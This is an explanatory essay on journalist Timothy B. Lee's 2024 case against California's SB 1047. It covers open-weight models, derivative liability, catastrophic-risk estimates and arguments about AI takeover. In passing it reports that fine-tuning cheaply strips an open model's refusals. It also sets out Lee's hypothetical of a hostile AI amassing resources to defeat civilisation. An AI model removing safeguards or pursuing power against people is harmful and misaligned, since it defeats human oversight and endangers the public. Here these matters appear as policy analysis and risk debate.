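# Timothy B. Lee's skeptical case against California's SB 1047

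## What was SB 1047, and how did Timothy B. Lee come to write about it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model to write a safety policy for the model, assess whether it could cause mass casualties or damage on a similar scale, and answer to the state's attorney general if they fell short.

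Much of the opposition came from industry. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI and trade associations had campaigned against the bill, mostly arguing that it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. A narrower complaint concerned models that companies give away for anyone to download. Timothy B. Lee took up that complaint in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in late July 2024 in his newsletter, Understanding AI. Lee is a journalist with a master's degree in computer science who had earlier written for the Washington Post and the technology site Ars Technica. He argued that the bill could discourage companies like Meta from releasing their biggest models openly, and that this was hard to justify unless such models threatened humanity's existence. He conceded a fair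 amount to both camps, and the article does not call for a veto.

### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During training, a computer works through an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released the week of Lee's article, has 405 billion weights.

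Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The total is the model's training compute. The figure that matters for SB 1047 is 10^26 FLOPs. Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, which is useful because the bill's first duties apply then.

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It can then watch for misuse and cut people off. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Many people in the SB 1047 debate used "open source" to mean roughly the same thing. In *SB 1047* (2024), the staff of the Assembly Committee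 on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the usual trade-off, which is that independent experts can examine an open tool but bad actors can alter it.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on additional data. The modified copy is a derivative model. Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with the original training. The committee's staff illustrated this with leaked, possibly unreliable specifications for GPT-4, which put its original training at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour starts to shift after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. If both numbers are roughly right, a noticeable change takes something like a sixty-millionth as much text as the original training.

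### The bill as it stood in July

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047 published between February and September. The 3 July version was current until 19 August, so it is the one Lee was writing about, and the phrases he quoted match it. The text below comes from CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the news organisation's database of California legislation.

A newly trained model was a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model also qualified if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change both compute thresholds but not the $100 million minimum, which would rise with inflation unless the legislature passed another law. Wiener had added that minimum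 in June, when he also removed language that would have covered smaller models with similar performance.

No public model was known to meet the test. In June the committee's staff put the threshold at roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. The gap looked smaller a month later, when Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1, or 38 percent of the threshold. Lee thought it easy to imagine Meta's next generation exceeding it. He also estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at the time, so in mid-2024 the two conditions covered more or less the same models.

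The duties were there to prevent a "critical harm" that a covered model or a derivative caused or enabled. The July text listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
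- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that people could already get elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm.

Before training began, the developer had to set up cybersecurity strong enough for the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-funded adversaries. It also had to be able to shut the model down promptly, and it had to write a "safety and security protocol", the safety policy at the centre of the bill. That policy had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill gave little explanation of reasonable assurance, except that it fell short of full or practical certainty. The policy also had to name specific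 tests, state which results would be good enough, and give outsiders enough detail to repeat the tests. These requirements extended to derivative models, including copies that strangers had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, and this led to Lee's main objection.

The shutdown requirement was more limited than some critics feared. It applied only to copies a developer controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off a Llama model on somebody else's computer. The committee's staff told open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

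Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, add reasonable safeguards, and make sure, as far as it reasonably could, that people could trace any harm back to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. Every year a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and from 2028 it needed an annual outside audit. Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and planned a public cluster called CalCompute. Lee left most of this out of his summary, which covered cybersecurity, shutdown and the safety policy.

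The attorney general could enforce the whole bill by civil suit, and the Labor Commissioner could enforce parts of the whistleblower section. For violations from 2026 onward, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute the first time and 30 percent after that. Lee gave only the 10 percent figure. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum fines would be about $10 million and $30 million. Those are modest sums for Meta or Google, but the attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which under California law require proof of oppression, fraud or malice.

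A developer whose safety policy failed to meet the requirements had broken the law and could be fined, even if its model never harmed anybody. But courts could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

People disagreed from the start about whether this was a heavy burden. The committee's staff called the requirements "not onerous", arguing that they broadly matched national and international guidelines and what the leading developers already claimed to do. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the requirements vague and in places technically infeasible, and objected that developers could be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse of their models. Lee's worry about open weights is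 closely related to that objection about liability.

The bill's path through the legislature, with Lee's article in its place, went as follows:

- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduced the bill.
- **21 May:** The Senate passed it 32 to 1, with seven senators not voting.
- **June and early July:** Two Assembly policy committees approved it, 8 to 0 and 9 to 1. The text Lee discussed followed on 3 July.
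- **Late July:** Wiener defended the bill at Y Combinator, and Lee published his article.
- **19 and 22 August:** New versions appeared, with "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance".
- **28 August:** The Assembly passed the bill. Published totals for this vote differ, but the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) has 48 members in favour.
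- **29 August:** The Senate accepted the amended bill, 30 to 9.
- **9 September:** The bill went to the governor.
- **29 September:** Newsom vetoed it.

### The Y Combinator event and Lee's article

Lee's article opens on a Thursday at the San Francisco headquarters of Y Combinator, a well-known investor in very young companies. Wiener had come to defend his bill to a skeptical crowd. Many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, so a law that made Meta more cautious could hurt them even though it placed no duties on them. Wiener told the audience that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down.

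The next speaker was Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer and one of the bill's most prominent critics. Ng said that some of the requirements left him unsure what a developer would have to do to meet them. He also wrote an open letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, in which he called the bill an attack on open source and argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, for instance, and more money for safety research.

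Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, said at the same event that open-weight models help smaller companies bring their ideas to market. The remarks Lee quoted support open-weight models in general but don't show what she thought of SB 1047.

Lee had spent the week talking to supporters and critics, and he told readers of Understanding AI that he found the debate confusing. The bill kept changing, and some critics were still attacking provisions that Wiener had removed. Lee credited Wiener with listening and narrowing the bill in important ways, but he still thought the critics were right on the fundamental point, that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models. His position was milder than Ng's. He did not accuse Wiener of wanting to end open release, and he acknowledged that the $100 million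 threshold might leave the law with little effect if training became cheap enough.

Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill. Lee considered the last the most important. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, regards powerful AI as a probable existential risk. Lee thought this sponsorship explained why the bill would burden open-weight models so heavily. If the largest models really were that dangerous, he wrote, it would make sense to regulate them strictly and not to let just anyone have them.

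Lee reported that insiders gave the bill a good chance of passing the Assembly, and he judged that a veto might be the opponents' best hope of stopping it. He was assessing the odds as a reporter, not recommending that Newsom veto the bill.

The late-July article appears to be the only post Lee devoted to SB 1047. It came out about three weeks before the August amendments and two months before the veto, so it can't be read as a judgment of the version that reached Newsom's desk. Lee wrote that the bill "seems like overkill" if large models pose no existential risk, but he did not try to show in the article that they pose none, which leaves a large part of the argument open.

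## Why did Lee think the bill could stop the release of open-weight models?

Under the bill, a developer's duties covered modified versions of its model as well as the original, including versions made by strangers. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bomb-making, but anyone who downloads the weights can train those refusals away, and Meta probably can't stop them. The bill still required assurance about what the modified copies might do, so Lee concluded in Understanding AI that Meta might have no way to comply except by not releasing the weights.

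### From derivative models to cautious lawyers

Lee was right about derivative models. Under the July text, a derivative was any copy of a covered model, whether unmodified, combined with other software, or fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 from scratch, so someone else could have used almost four-fifths of that compute to fine-tune a developer's model, and the result would still have counted as a derivative of the original developer's model.

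Some duties, such as shutting derivatives down and protecting them from hackers, applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The safety policy and the duty to add reasonable safeguards had no such limit. A developer couldn't use a licence to shift liability onto other people either, because the bill voided contract terms that did so in exchange for access to a product.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 38 percent of the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it was exempt from these requirements no matter what people did with it. But a successor trained with about 2.7 times as much compute would have passed the threshold.

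Hardly anyone disputed that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Ng wrote in an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, that nobody knew how to defend an open model against it. The bill's defenders agreed that it was possible. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an article mostly about critics' errors, reported that stripping the safeguards from a leading open model cost less than $2.50 and took 45 minutes.

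Everyone accepts that an open-weight model's refusals will be removed, so the disagreement is about what its developer could still promise. A model can be safe because it refuses to help with an attack or because it can't help much. Fine-tuning for a couple of dollars removes the refusals, but it is unlikely to turn a model that is mediocre at hacking into an excellent one. So Meta could have removed the refusals itself, tested what the model could then do, and published the weights if the results were reassuring. The bill's July text pointed developers towards something like this, since it required tests that accounted for later modifications.

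Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, written about an earlier draft, described the process similarly. Meta would spend a small fraction of its training costs to check that a new Llama couldn't help anyone make nuclear weapons. It could then release the model, and outside developers could retrain it however they liked. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter about AI and supported the bill, gave developers much the same advice in his *Guide to SB 1047* in August. He told them to assume that some users would get past a model's safeguards and to test the model accordingly.

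This reply narrows Lee's argument a lot. Among open-weight models above the threshold, the bill would have blocked only those with dangerous abilities and those whose developers couldn't tell whether they had them. Lee's article doesn't separate these cases from the rest. The second group could still have been large. Brookings conceded that it is difficult to bring out everything a leading model can do and that the industry was still working out how to test for it, so an honest developer could run every test it knew of and still have doubts.

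Finally, Lee argued that legal uncertainty would make companies cautious, because big companies and their lawyers are "a conservative bunch". If some readings of a law involve millions of dollars of liability, a good lawyer will tell the client to play it safe. For Meta, that would mean not releasing the weights of any model above the threshold. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also predicted, in remarks that Reason quoted, that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse.

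Lee's prediction about how cautious Meta's lawyers would be is plausible, but it is the least supported part of his argument. His article quotes nobody from Meta's legal department, and Lofgren agrees with him but adds no evidence. A lawyer's caution would depend on how much the company stood to lose and how easily the state could win.

### An invented case under the July text

Suppose a fictional company, Orchard, spends $200 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights in 2026. A stranger spends a few dollars fine-tuning the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, follows its instructions for attacking California's electricity grid, and causes $600 million of damage. The attorney general then sues Orchard.

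The attack would not in itself have put Orchard in breach. Under the July text, a developer broke the law by failing to meet one of the bill's requirements, so the state would have to prove roughly the following:

1. **The model was covered and the stranger's copy was a derivative.** This is easy. Orchard exceeded both thresholds, and the stranger's fine-tuning was nowhere near 3 × 10^25 operations.
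2. **The risk was one of critical harm.** The grid is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. But the state would also have to show that the model gave "precise instructions", and that the stranger couldn't have found the same information somewhere other than a covered model.
3. **Orchard failed in one of its duties.** The state could argue that Orchard's safety policy didn't provide reasonable assurance about derivatives, that its safeguards weren't reasonable, or that it released the model despite an unreasonable risk.

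Orchard and the state would mostly argue over the third point. Orchard would present its test results and argue that it had no good reason to expect this. The state would reply that everyone in the industry knew how cheaply a stranger could remove the refusals.

If the state won, the maximum fine for a first violation would be 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $20 million. For a later violation it would be 30 percent, or $60 million. Neither figure depends on the size of the attack. The attorney general could also seek damages, for which the $600 million loss would matter a great deal, but the state would presumably have to show that Orchard's failure had caused it. A court could order Orchard to delete its own copies of the model, but that would not remove the stranger's copy.

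The fine alone probably wouldn't frighten a company that can afford a $200 million training run. Lee mentioned both the fine and punitive damages, but a lawyer would have much more reason to worry about the company paying for damage from someone else's attack.

The state's case could fail if the stranger could have got the same instructions from a textbook, or from an older model below the threshold, because the attack would then not count as a critical harm. Orchard's legal risk would be greatest if its model were the first that could give this kind of help. Even without an attack, the state could have sought the $20 million fine if it could show that Orchard's safety policy was inadequate.

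### Would developers have been liable anyway?

Supporters answered worries about liability by saying that it already existed. Under tort law, which lets people sue over harm done to them, anyone who fails to take reasonable care can have to pay for the foreseeable results. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August version from the bill's supporters, made this point and argued that the bill gave developers more clarity. Brookings added that the bill's effect on open release mattered only to the extent that tort law didn't already impose a similar standard.

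Mowshowitz replied to the critics that a company planning a negligent release was already exposed to ruinous lawsuits, and that the bill left careful releases alone. He stressed that a developer would not be liable just because a stranger fine-tuned and misused its model. The developer's failure to take reasonable care had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, and the attacker must have had no other way of doing the same thing.

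This is a good reply to anyone who thought the bill invented the idea of holding developers responsible. It works less well against Lee, partly because Mowshowitz and the supporters' guide were describing the August version, which used the reasonable-care standard from negligence law. Lee was writing about an earlier version that required reasonable assurance, which Brookings thought was probably stricter. An ordinary negligence suit also requires that someone was harmed, while the July text allowed fines for a bad safety policy alone.

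Even where the bill kept the underlying standard the same, it would change a developer's chances of facing a successful lawsuit. Mowshowitz himself said that the attorney general would have clear authority to sue, that plaintiffs could compare a company's conduct with its written policy, and that nobody could argue any longer that derivatives were someone else's problem. He believed that developers were already responsible for derivatives, but Brookings described no case in which a court had held a developer liable for a stranger's fine-tuned copy. A lawyer at Meta could reasonably have thought the company's legal position was uncertain before the bill and would be noticeably worse after it. The paperwork could also have helped a company, since a thorough policy and good records would make it easier to show that it had been careful.

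Brookings conceded a fair amount of what Lee claimed. It accepted that the bill would make open release harder to the extent that a jury considered it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It thought a jury might well take that view, because people can easily remove the safeguards.

Ng was worried about juries too, but most of his objections would apply equally to a company that kept its weights private. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he asked how a team could describe, under penalty of perjury, the critical harms its model might enable when leading researchers didn't know. He imagined a developer who takes sincere precautions today and a few years later faces an aggressive prosecutor and a jury with different views about AI. He also expected lobbyists to capture the new state regulator.

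Brookings answered the point about perjury by saying that California convicts people of it only when they state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. Clearer drafting might have resolved some of Ng's other complaints, but Lee's central point would have remained, because Meta could not control a model that strangers had downloaded, even if the company understood its duties perfectly.

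Lee was also more open to regulating the big AI companies. The day after the veto, he wrote in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) that Wiener's approach might have worked if it had covered only proprietary models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already took many of the required precautions and could easily afford the rest. The bill didn't ban large open-weight models outright, but he still thought it "came pretty close."

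### Trucks and computer chips

Lee thought the derivative rule was unreasonable as well as difficult to satisfy, and he compared it to a similar rule for trucks. Trucks have many uses, but someone can fill one with fertilizer and diesel fuel to make a bomb. If the law required manufacturers to certify that nobody would use their trucks for critical harms, they might have no way to comply, and the law would come close to banning trucks because of a few bombers. Lee thought the same reasoning applied to large language models. Somebody may well use one in a cyberattack that does more than $500 million of damage, while many other people use the same model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

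The analogy works as an argument against requiring a manufacturer to guarantee that no customer will misuse its product. Neither Ford nor Meta knows what each user intends, nearly all users intend nothing bad, and a company that had to rule out every misuse would have to stop distributing its product.

But the July text required reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk, not certainty. Brookings listed the belief that developers had to guarantee safety among the main misreadings of the bill. Lee quoted the correct standard earlier in his article, but when he discussed the trucks, he described a stricter law than the actual bill.

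Trucks also differ from models in two relevant ways. A would-be bomber who can't get one make of truck will get another, so no single manufacturer has much effect on whether the attack happens. The bill was aimed at models that do make a difference, which is why it excluded information available elsewhere. A truck bomb also destroys the truck, whereas the owner of a fine-tuned model still has it after an attack, can copy it for almost nothing, and can run many copies at once. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of North Korea fine-tuning a future Llama and running millions of copies to hack infrastructure or develop biological weapons.

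The analogy does raise a good legal question. If someone used a Llama model in a major cyberattack and the state sued, Lee asked, could Meta argue that the risk had been reasonable because the model did so much good elsewhere? He thought it was hard to predict whether that defence would succeed.

The July text doesn't settle whether a model's benefits count in judging whether its risks are unreasonable. The bill listed what the new state regulator had to include in sample jury instructions. The list covered the quality of a developer's safety policy, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how well the developer had investigated the risks, but not the model's benefits. The supporters' guide didn't clarify much, since it defined an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable".

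Mowshowitz was confident that reasonable care involves weighing a precaution's benefits against its drawbacks, and he said the rule for nuclear power does not. If he was right, Meta would have had a decent argument. Withholding a model's weights is the only precaution certain to keep them from attackers, but it would also deprive the public of everything it would have gained from the release. A court might therefore have let Meta bring up the model's defensive uses. But Mowshowitz was describing the August standard, and Meta would have to make its argument to jurors who had just heard about $600 million of damage. To that extent, Lee's uncertainty seems justified.

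After the veto, Lee used computer chips instead of trucks in his analogy. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who foresees remote-controlled bombs, hidden cameras in locker rooms, spam and hacking, and therefore makes Intel and Motorola test every new chip for its potential to enable critical harm. Lee thought this would be a mistake because the danger lies in the finished device. The same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* has a very similar comparison, in which nobody can tell from examining a blender's electric motor whether the blender is safe. Ng credited the underlying idea to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

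The truck analogy suggests that a law should make room for a product's benefits, while the chip analogy suggests that legislators should leave models alone and regulate what people build with them. By September, then, Lee had moved closer to Ng's position. The new argument is weakest for open weights, though. Lee wrote that nobody ships a bare AI model to consumers, but publishing the weights gives a bare model to anyone who wants it, including people who will never build a product that a regulator could inspect. Rules for medical apps and self-driving cars won't apply to a criminal group that assembles its own hacking system.

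### What would the public have lost?

The question about benefits matters only if the benefits are large. Lee argued briefly that open-weight models are valuable to startups, academic researchers and people who want to run a language model on their own devices. For the rest of his case, he relied mainly on Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Lina Khan.

Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Llama 3.1 to explain why Meta was giving away models that had cost millions of dollars to train. He argued that openness served Meta's own interests. The company had saved billions after it released its server and data centre designs and suppliers standardised on them. Outsiders had also improved its free programming tools, such as PyTorch, which engineers use to build AI models. He also argued that open models would benefit the public by giving more people access to AI, keeping power from concentrating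 in a few companies, and making the technology safer.

At Y Combinator, Khan argued that open-weight models would promote competition at every level of the AI industry, from hardware to finished apps, and thereby encourage innovation.

Zuckerberg had an obvious commercial interest, but his account of Meta's savings makes it believable that the company would keep releasing models if it legally could. Neither he nor Khan, as Lee quoted them, quantified the public benefit of the very largest open models, the only ones the bill would have affected. Startups and universities could have kept using Llama 3.1 405B, which Lee called by far the most powerful open-weight model released up to that point, and any other model below the threshold.

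Lee thought there was a good chance that training costs would rise above $100 million as the best models improved, but stay low enough that Meta could still afford to give its models away. He worried that the bill could then split the market into stronger proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

Mowshowitz told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped a company from releasing a model, this was a sign that the company "should have been stopped". In his August guide he added that if the law held back open models more than closed ones, it would be because the open models were more dangerous. Lee agreed with this logic for truly existential dangers but found it "more dubious" for what he called garden-variety risks.

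Lee and Mowshowitz disagreed partly about how much danger is acceptable and partly about which releases the law would stop. Mowshowitz had in mind a company that knows its model could enable a catastrophe, can't find a reasonable way to prevent it, and wants to release the model anyway. Lee was thinking of a company whose model is probably fine but that holds it back to avoid the legal risk. If most of the models held back were of the second kind, the public would lose useful technology for very little gain in safety.

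## Why did Lee doubt the catastrophic risks behind the bill?

How much safer the bill would have made the public depends on how dangerous the largest models are. Lee wrote in his July article in Understanding AI that strict rules made sense if such models threatened humanity's existence, and were overkill if they didn't. His other writing leaves little doubt that he thought they didn't.

The conditional overlooks harms short of extinction. A model that could never threaten the whole species might still help somebody kill thousands of people. Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The expected damage is $100 million, roughly the cost of the computing power for the cheapest covered model. Someone who doesn't believe AI could cause extinction could still think that risk worth some testing. It is harder to say whether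 it would justify keeping the weights private, because nobody has measured the benefits of releasing them. Lee accepted that someone might well use a future model in a very damaging attack, and his truck analogy was about how to weigh that danger. He doubted that AI systems would seize power from people.

Takeover also doesn't have to be likely to matter. Someone who is 95 percent sure that it won't happen falls under neither half of Lee's conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field of AI. By that standard, Lee would need to be very confident that takeover won't happen in order to dismiss the risk.

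### Hendrycks's 80 percent

Lee connected the bill to existential risk through Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored it. According to Lee, Hendrycks believed there was an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk "in the coming years". Lee didn't say when Hendrycks gave this estimate or what he assumed in making it.

Dan Hendrycks's 80 percent estimate dates from 2023 and has two versions. In *Dan Hendrycks*, a TIME profile from the second half of that year, he worried that countries would start an AI arms race unless they coordinated closely. He gave an 80 percent chance that such a race, if it happened, would end in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance of a race would therefore get 40 percent, plus whatever they added for other routes to disaster. The second version is unconditional.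 The Yudkowsky and Soares website quotes Hendrycks in 2023 as putting his "p(doom)", or estimated chance of an AI catastrophe, above 80 percent and saying it had been about 20 percent two years earlier.

Lee's paraphrase differs slightly from both versions. A chance that AI will *pose a risk* is a weaker claim than a chance that it will cause the catastrophe, so, if anything, Lee understated what Hendrycks believed. The estimate was also at least six months old by July 2024, and it had quadrupled in the two years before Hendrycks gave it.

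The number is also less relevant to SB 1047 than it looks. According to the TIME profile, Hendrycks thought the most dangerous competition would be between militaries and called the corporate labs "potentially a bit of a distraction". A California law on what companies must do before releasing a model wouldn't do much about an arms race between countries.

The exact figure shouldn't carry much weight. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has given estimates from 10 percent to more than 50 percent, and the higher figure is his own impression before he allows for people who disagree with him. People also mean different things by doom, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes it as a catch-all that includes both criminals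 using AI as a weapon and systems escaping human control.

Hendrycks was at the high end, but many others in the field also took the danger seriously. In a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading AI conferences, which the Yudkowsky and Soares website cites, 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Lee correctly described what the sponsor's leader believed, but he was wrong if he meant to suggest it was eccentric.

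It's less clear what follows for the bill, because people can have good reasons to support a bill even if they reject the beliefs that motivated its sponsor. Most of the harms the bill lists involve people misusing a model. The item closest to takeover covers a model acting with limited human oversight, and $500 million of damage would have been enough to trigger it.

Lee noticed that the bill was poorly suited to the fear of takeover. As computing got cheaper, the $100 million minimum would exempt increasingly powerful models. He thought this would be a failure for anyone worried about existential risk, since the danger depends on a model's capabilities rather than its cost. He suggested that supporters with this worry might accept the compromise because they expected training costs to keep rising. He may be right, but then bargaining did a good deal to shape the final bill, and Hendrycks's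 estimate explains only part of it.

### The professors' letter

About two weeks after Lee's article, four prominent academics made the case for the bill. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned first that people could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure or develop dangerous weapons. They thought that autonomous agents, AI systems that take significant actions without human direction, would make these risks worse. Yoshua Bengio and Hinton have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.

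The four professors called the bill "remarkably light-touch" compared with the dangers, and complained that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer regulations than sandwich shops. Companies would not need a licence or official permission to train or release a model, and they would assess their own risks. The bill also did not impose strict liability, which would have made them pay for a catastrophe however careful they had been. Large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily, but the professors didn't trust them to keep those promises under commercial pressure.

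Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said there was a real possibility that some would emerge within years rather than decades. They added that if the risks really were fictional, companies should have no problem being accountable for mitigating them.

That last argument doesn't work against Lee, since the state could seek a fine for a poor safety policy even if the model was harmless. The letter also never mentions open-weight models, so it doesn't address the drawback that Lee cared about. But it does avoid his conditional, because a governor could think Hendrycks was wildly wrong about extinction and still accept every danger the professors described.

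The letter is weak on evidence. The professors relied mostly on their standing as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", and Lee was sympathetic to two researchers who thought this kind of expertise didn't count for much.

### Why Lee doubted a takeover

Those researchers were Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. Lee set out their views in *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, a post on Understanding AI about their book *AI Snake Oil*. The post probably dates from October 2024, since Lee wrote that the book had come out the month before and referred to "California's failed SB 1047". He mentioned the bill in only one sentence, but the post is still a fair guide to what he thought in July, because he quoted his own essays from 2023 and noted that he and the two researchers had been making similar arguments.

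One argument is that AI systems can't become much more capable without learning from the real world, which is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody can write it down, and that much of the most valuable knowledge comes from experiments on people, such as drug trials. Their example was self-driving cars, which improved quickly at first and then spent years encountering rare situations on public roads. They thought that learning to deal with society as well as traffic would be harder still, and that technologists' predictions about this deserved "no special credence".

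Lee's own argument was about data. He argued that computing power is interchangeable, but a model meant to design rockets needs data about rockets, not more French literature. He quoted Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials for the light bulb's filament. Lee expected AI to speed up AI research, as it already had when Meta used older Llama models to generate training data for Llama 3.1. But he expected the acceleration to be smooth and thought a sudden leap to vastly superhuman AI was very unlikely.

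This argument is much stronger for some abilities than for others. A drug trial takes years, however clever its designer is. But a computer can check almost immediately whether a program runs or an attack on another program works, so a model can practise writing and attacking software without waiting for physical experiments. Cyberattacks were one of the main harms SB 1047 addressed, and the slowness of collecting real-world data is little reason to doubt that risk.

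Lee's second argument was that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that prehistoric humans could shape their environment only slightly better than animals, and concluded that people are powerful because of technology. Lee put more emphasis on society. He argued that intelligence mattered because it let people build large communities in which some could specialise in mining or metalwork, and that this specialisation made humans powerful. He also doubted that a conflict would have humans on one side and AI on the other, since people would have AI systems of their own.

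Lee seems to have posted an example in a reply under an earlier Understanding AI essay. In it, a hostile AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and wants an army that can defeat civilisation. It would need factories, which require permits in most rich countries. The workers would probably realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, it would also need ports and an airport before anyone could start on the factories. He concedes that a smarter AI might think of something better.

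The example assumes that the AI has to build its power from nothing while everyone else watches. Readers replied that people already take orders from software, such as warehouse workers who pack the items a system assigns and drivers who follow the map. Companies and armies may also willingly hand over control if their competitors gain an advantage that way. Lee agreed that humanity would be in trouble if it put AI in charge of everything and the AI then turned hostile. He wanted to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, but admitted that people might lack the foresight and discipline to do it. His confidence that AI won't take over therefore depends partly on governments and companies showing restraint, which people who fear a takeover are also asking for.

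"Six principles" therefore recommended defending against specific threats. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred this approach because they thought researchers could learn only a limited amount now about controlling a superintelligence that doesn't exist. They argued that people can already make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, so governments should improve laboratory security and keep regulating the components needed to engineer viruses. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Lee had made a similar proposal in 2023 for power plants and pipelines, drawing on the work of Matt Mittelsteadt at the Mercatus Center. Operators would "air gap" the critical computers by running them on a separate network with no connection to the internet.

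These proposals are sensible, but they count against SB 1047 only if a government has to choose between them and the bill. California could have regulated virus-synthesis laboratories and also required developers to test their models. The objection about hypothetical superintelligence also doesn't apply to most of the bill, which required developers to assess whether a particular model could help cause certain kinds of harm. A company can at least start to answer that question with experiments on existing systems.

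Narayanan and Kapoor still thought AI was important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared it to electricity and the internet, which they also considered normal technologies despite their enormous effects. They were arguing against the idea of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species.

### What Lee conceded in 2025

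A year after the veto, Lee reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in the Understanding AI article *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He divided their argument into three claims: that humans are on course to build superhuman AI, that it will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make it use that power well.

He largely accepted the first. Many skeptics outside the industry thought superintelligence was too far away to worry about, and Lee called them "too complacent". He didn't know when AI would surpass humans, but he expected enough progress over the next decade that people should start taking the question seriously. This was a change of emphasis from 2024, when he mostly stressed what would slow AI down.

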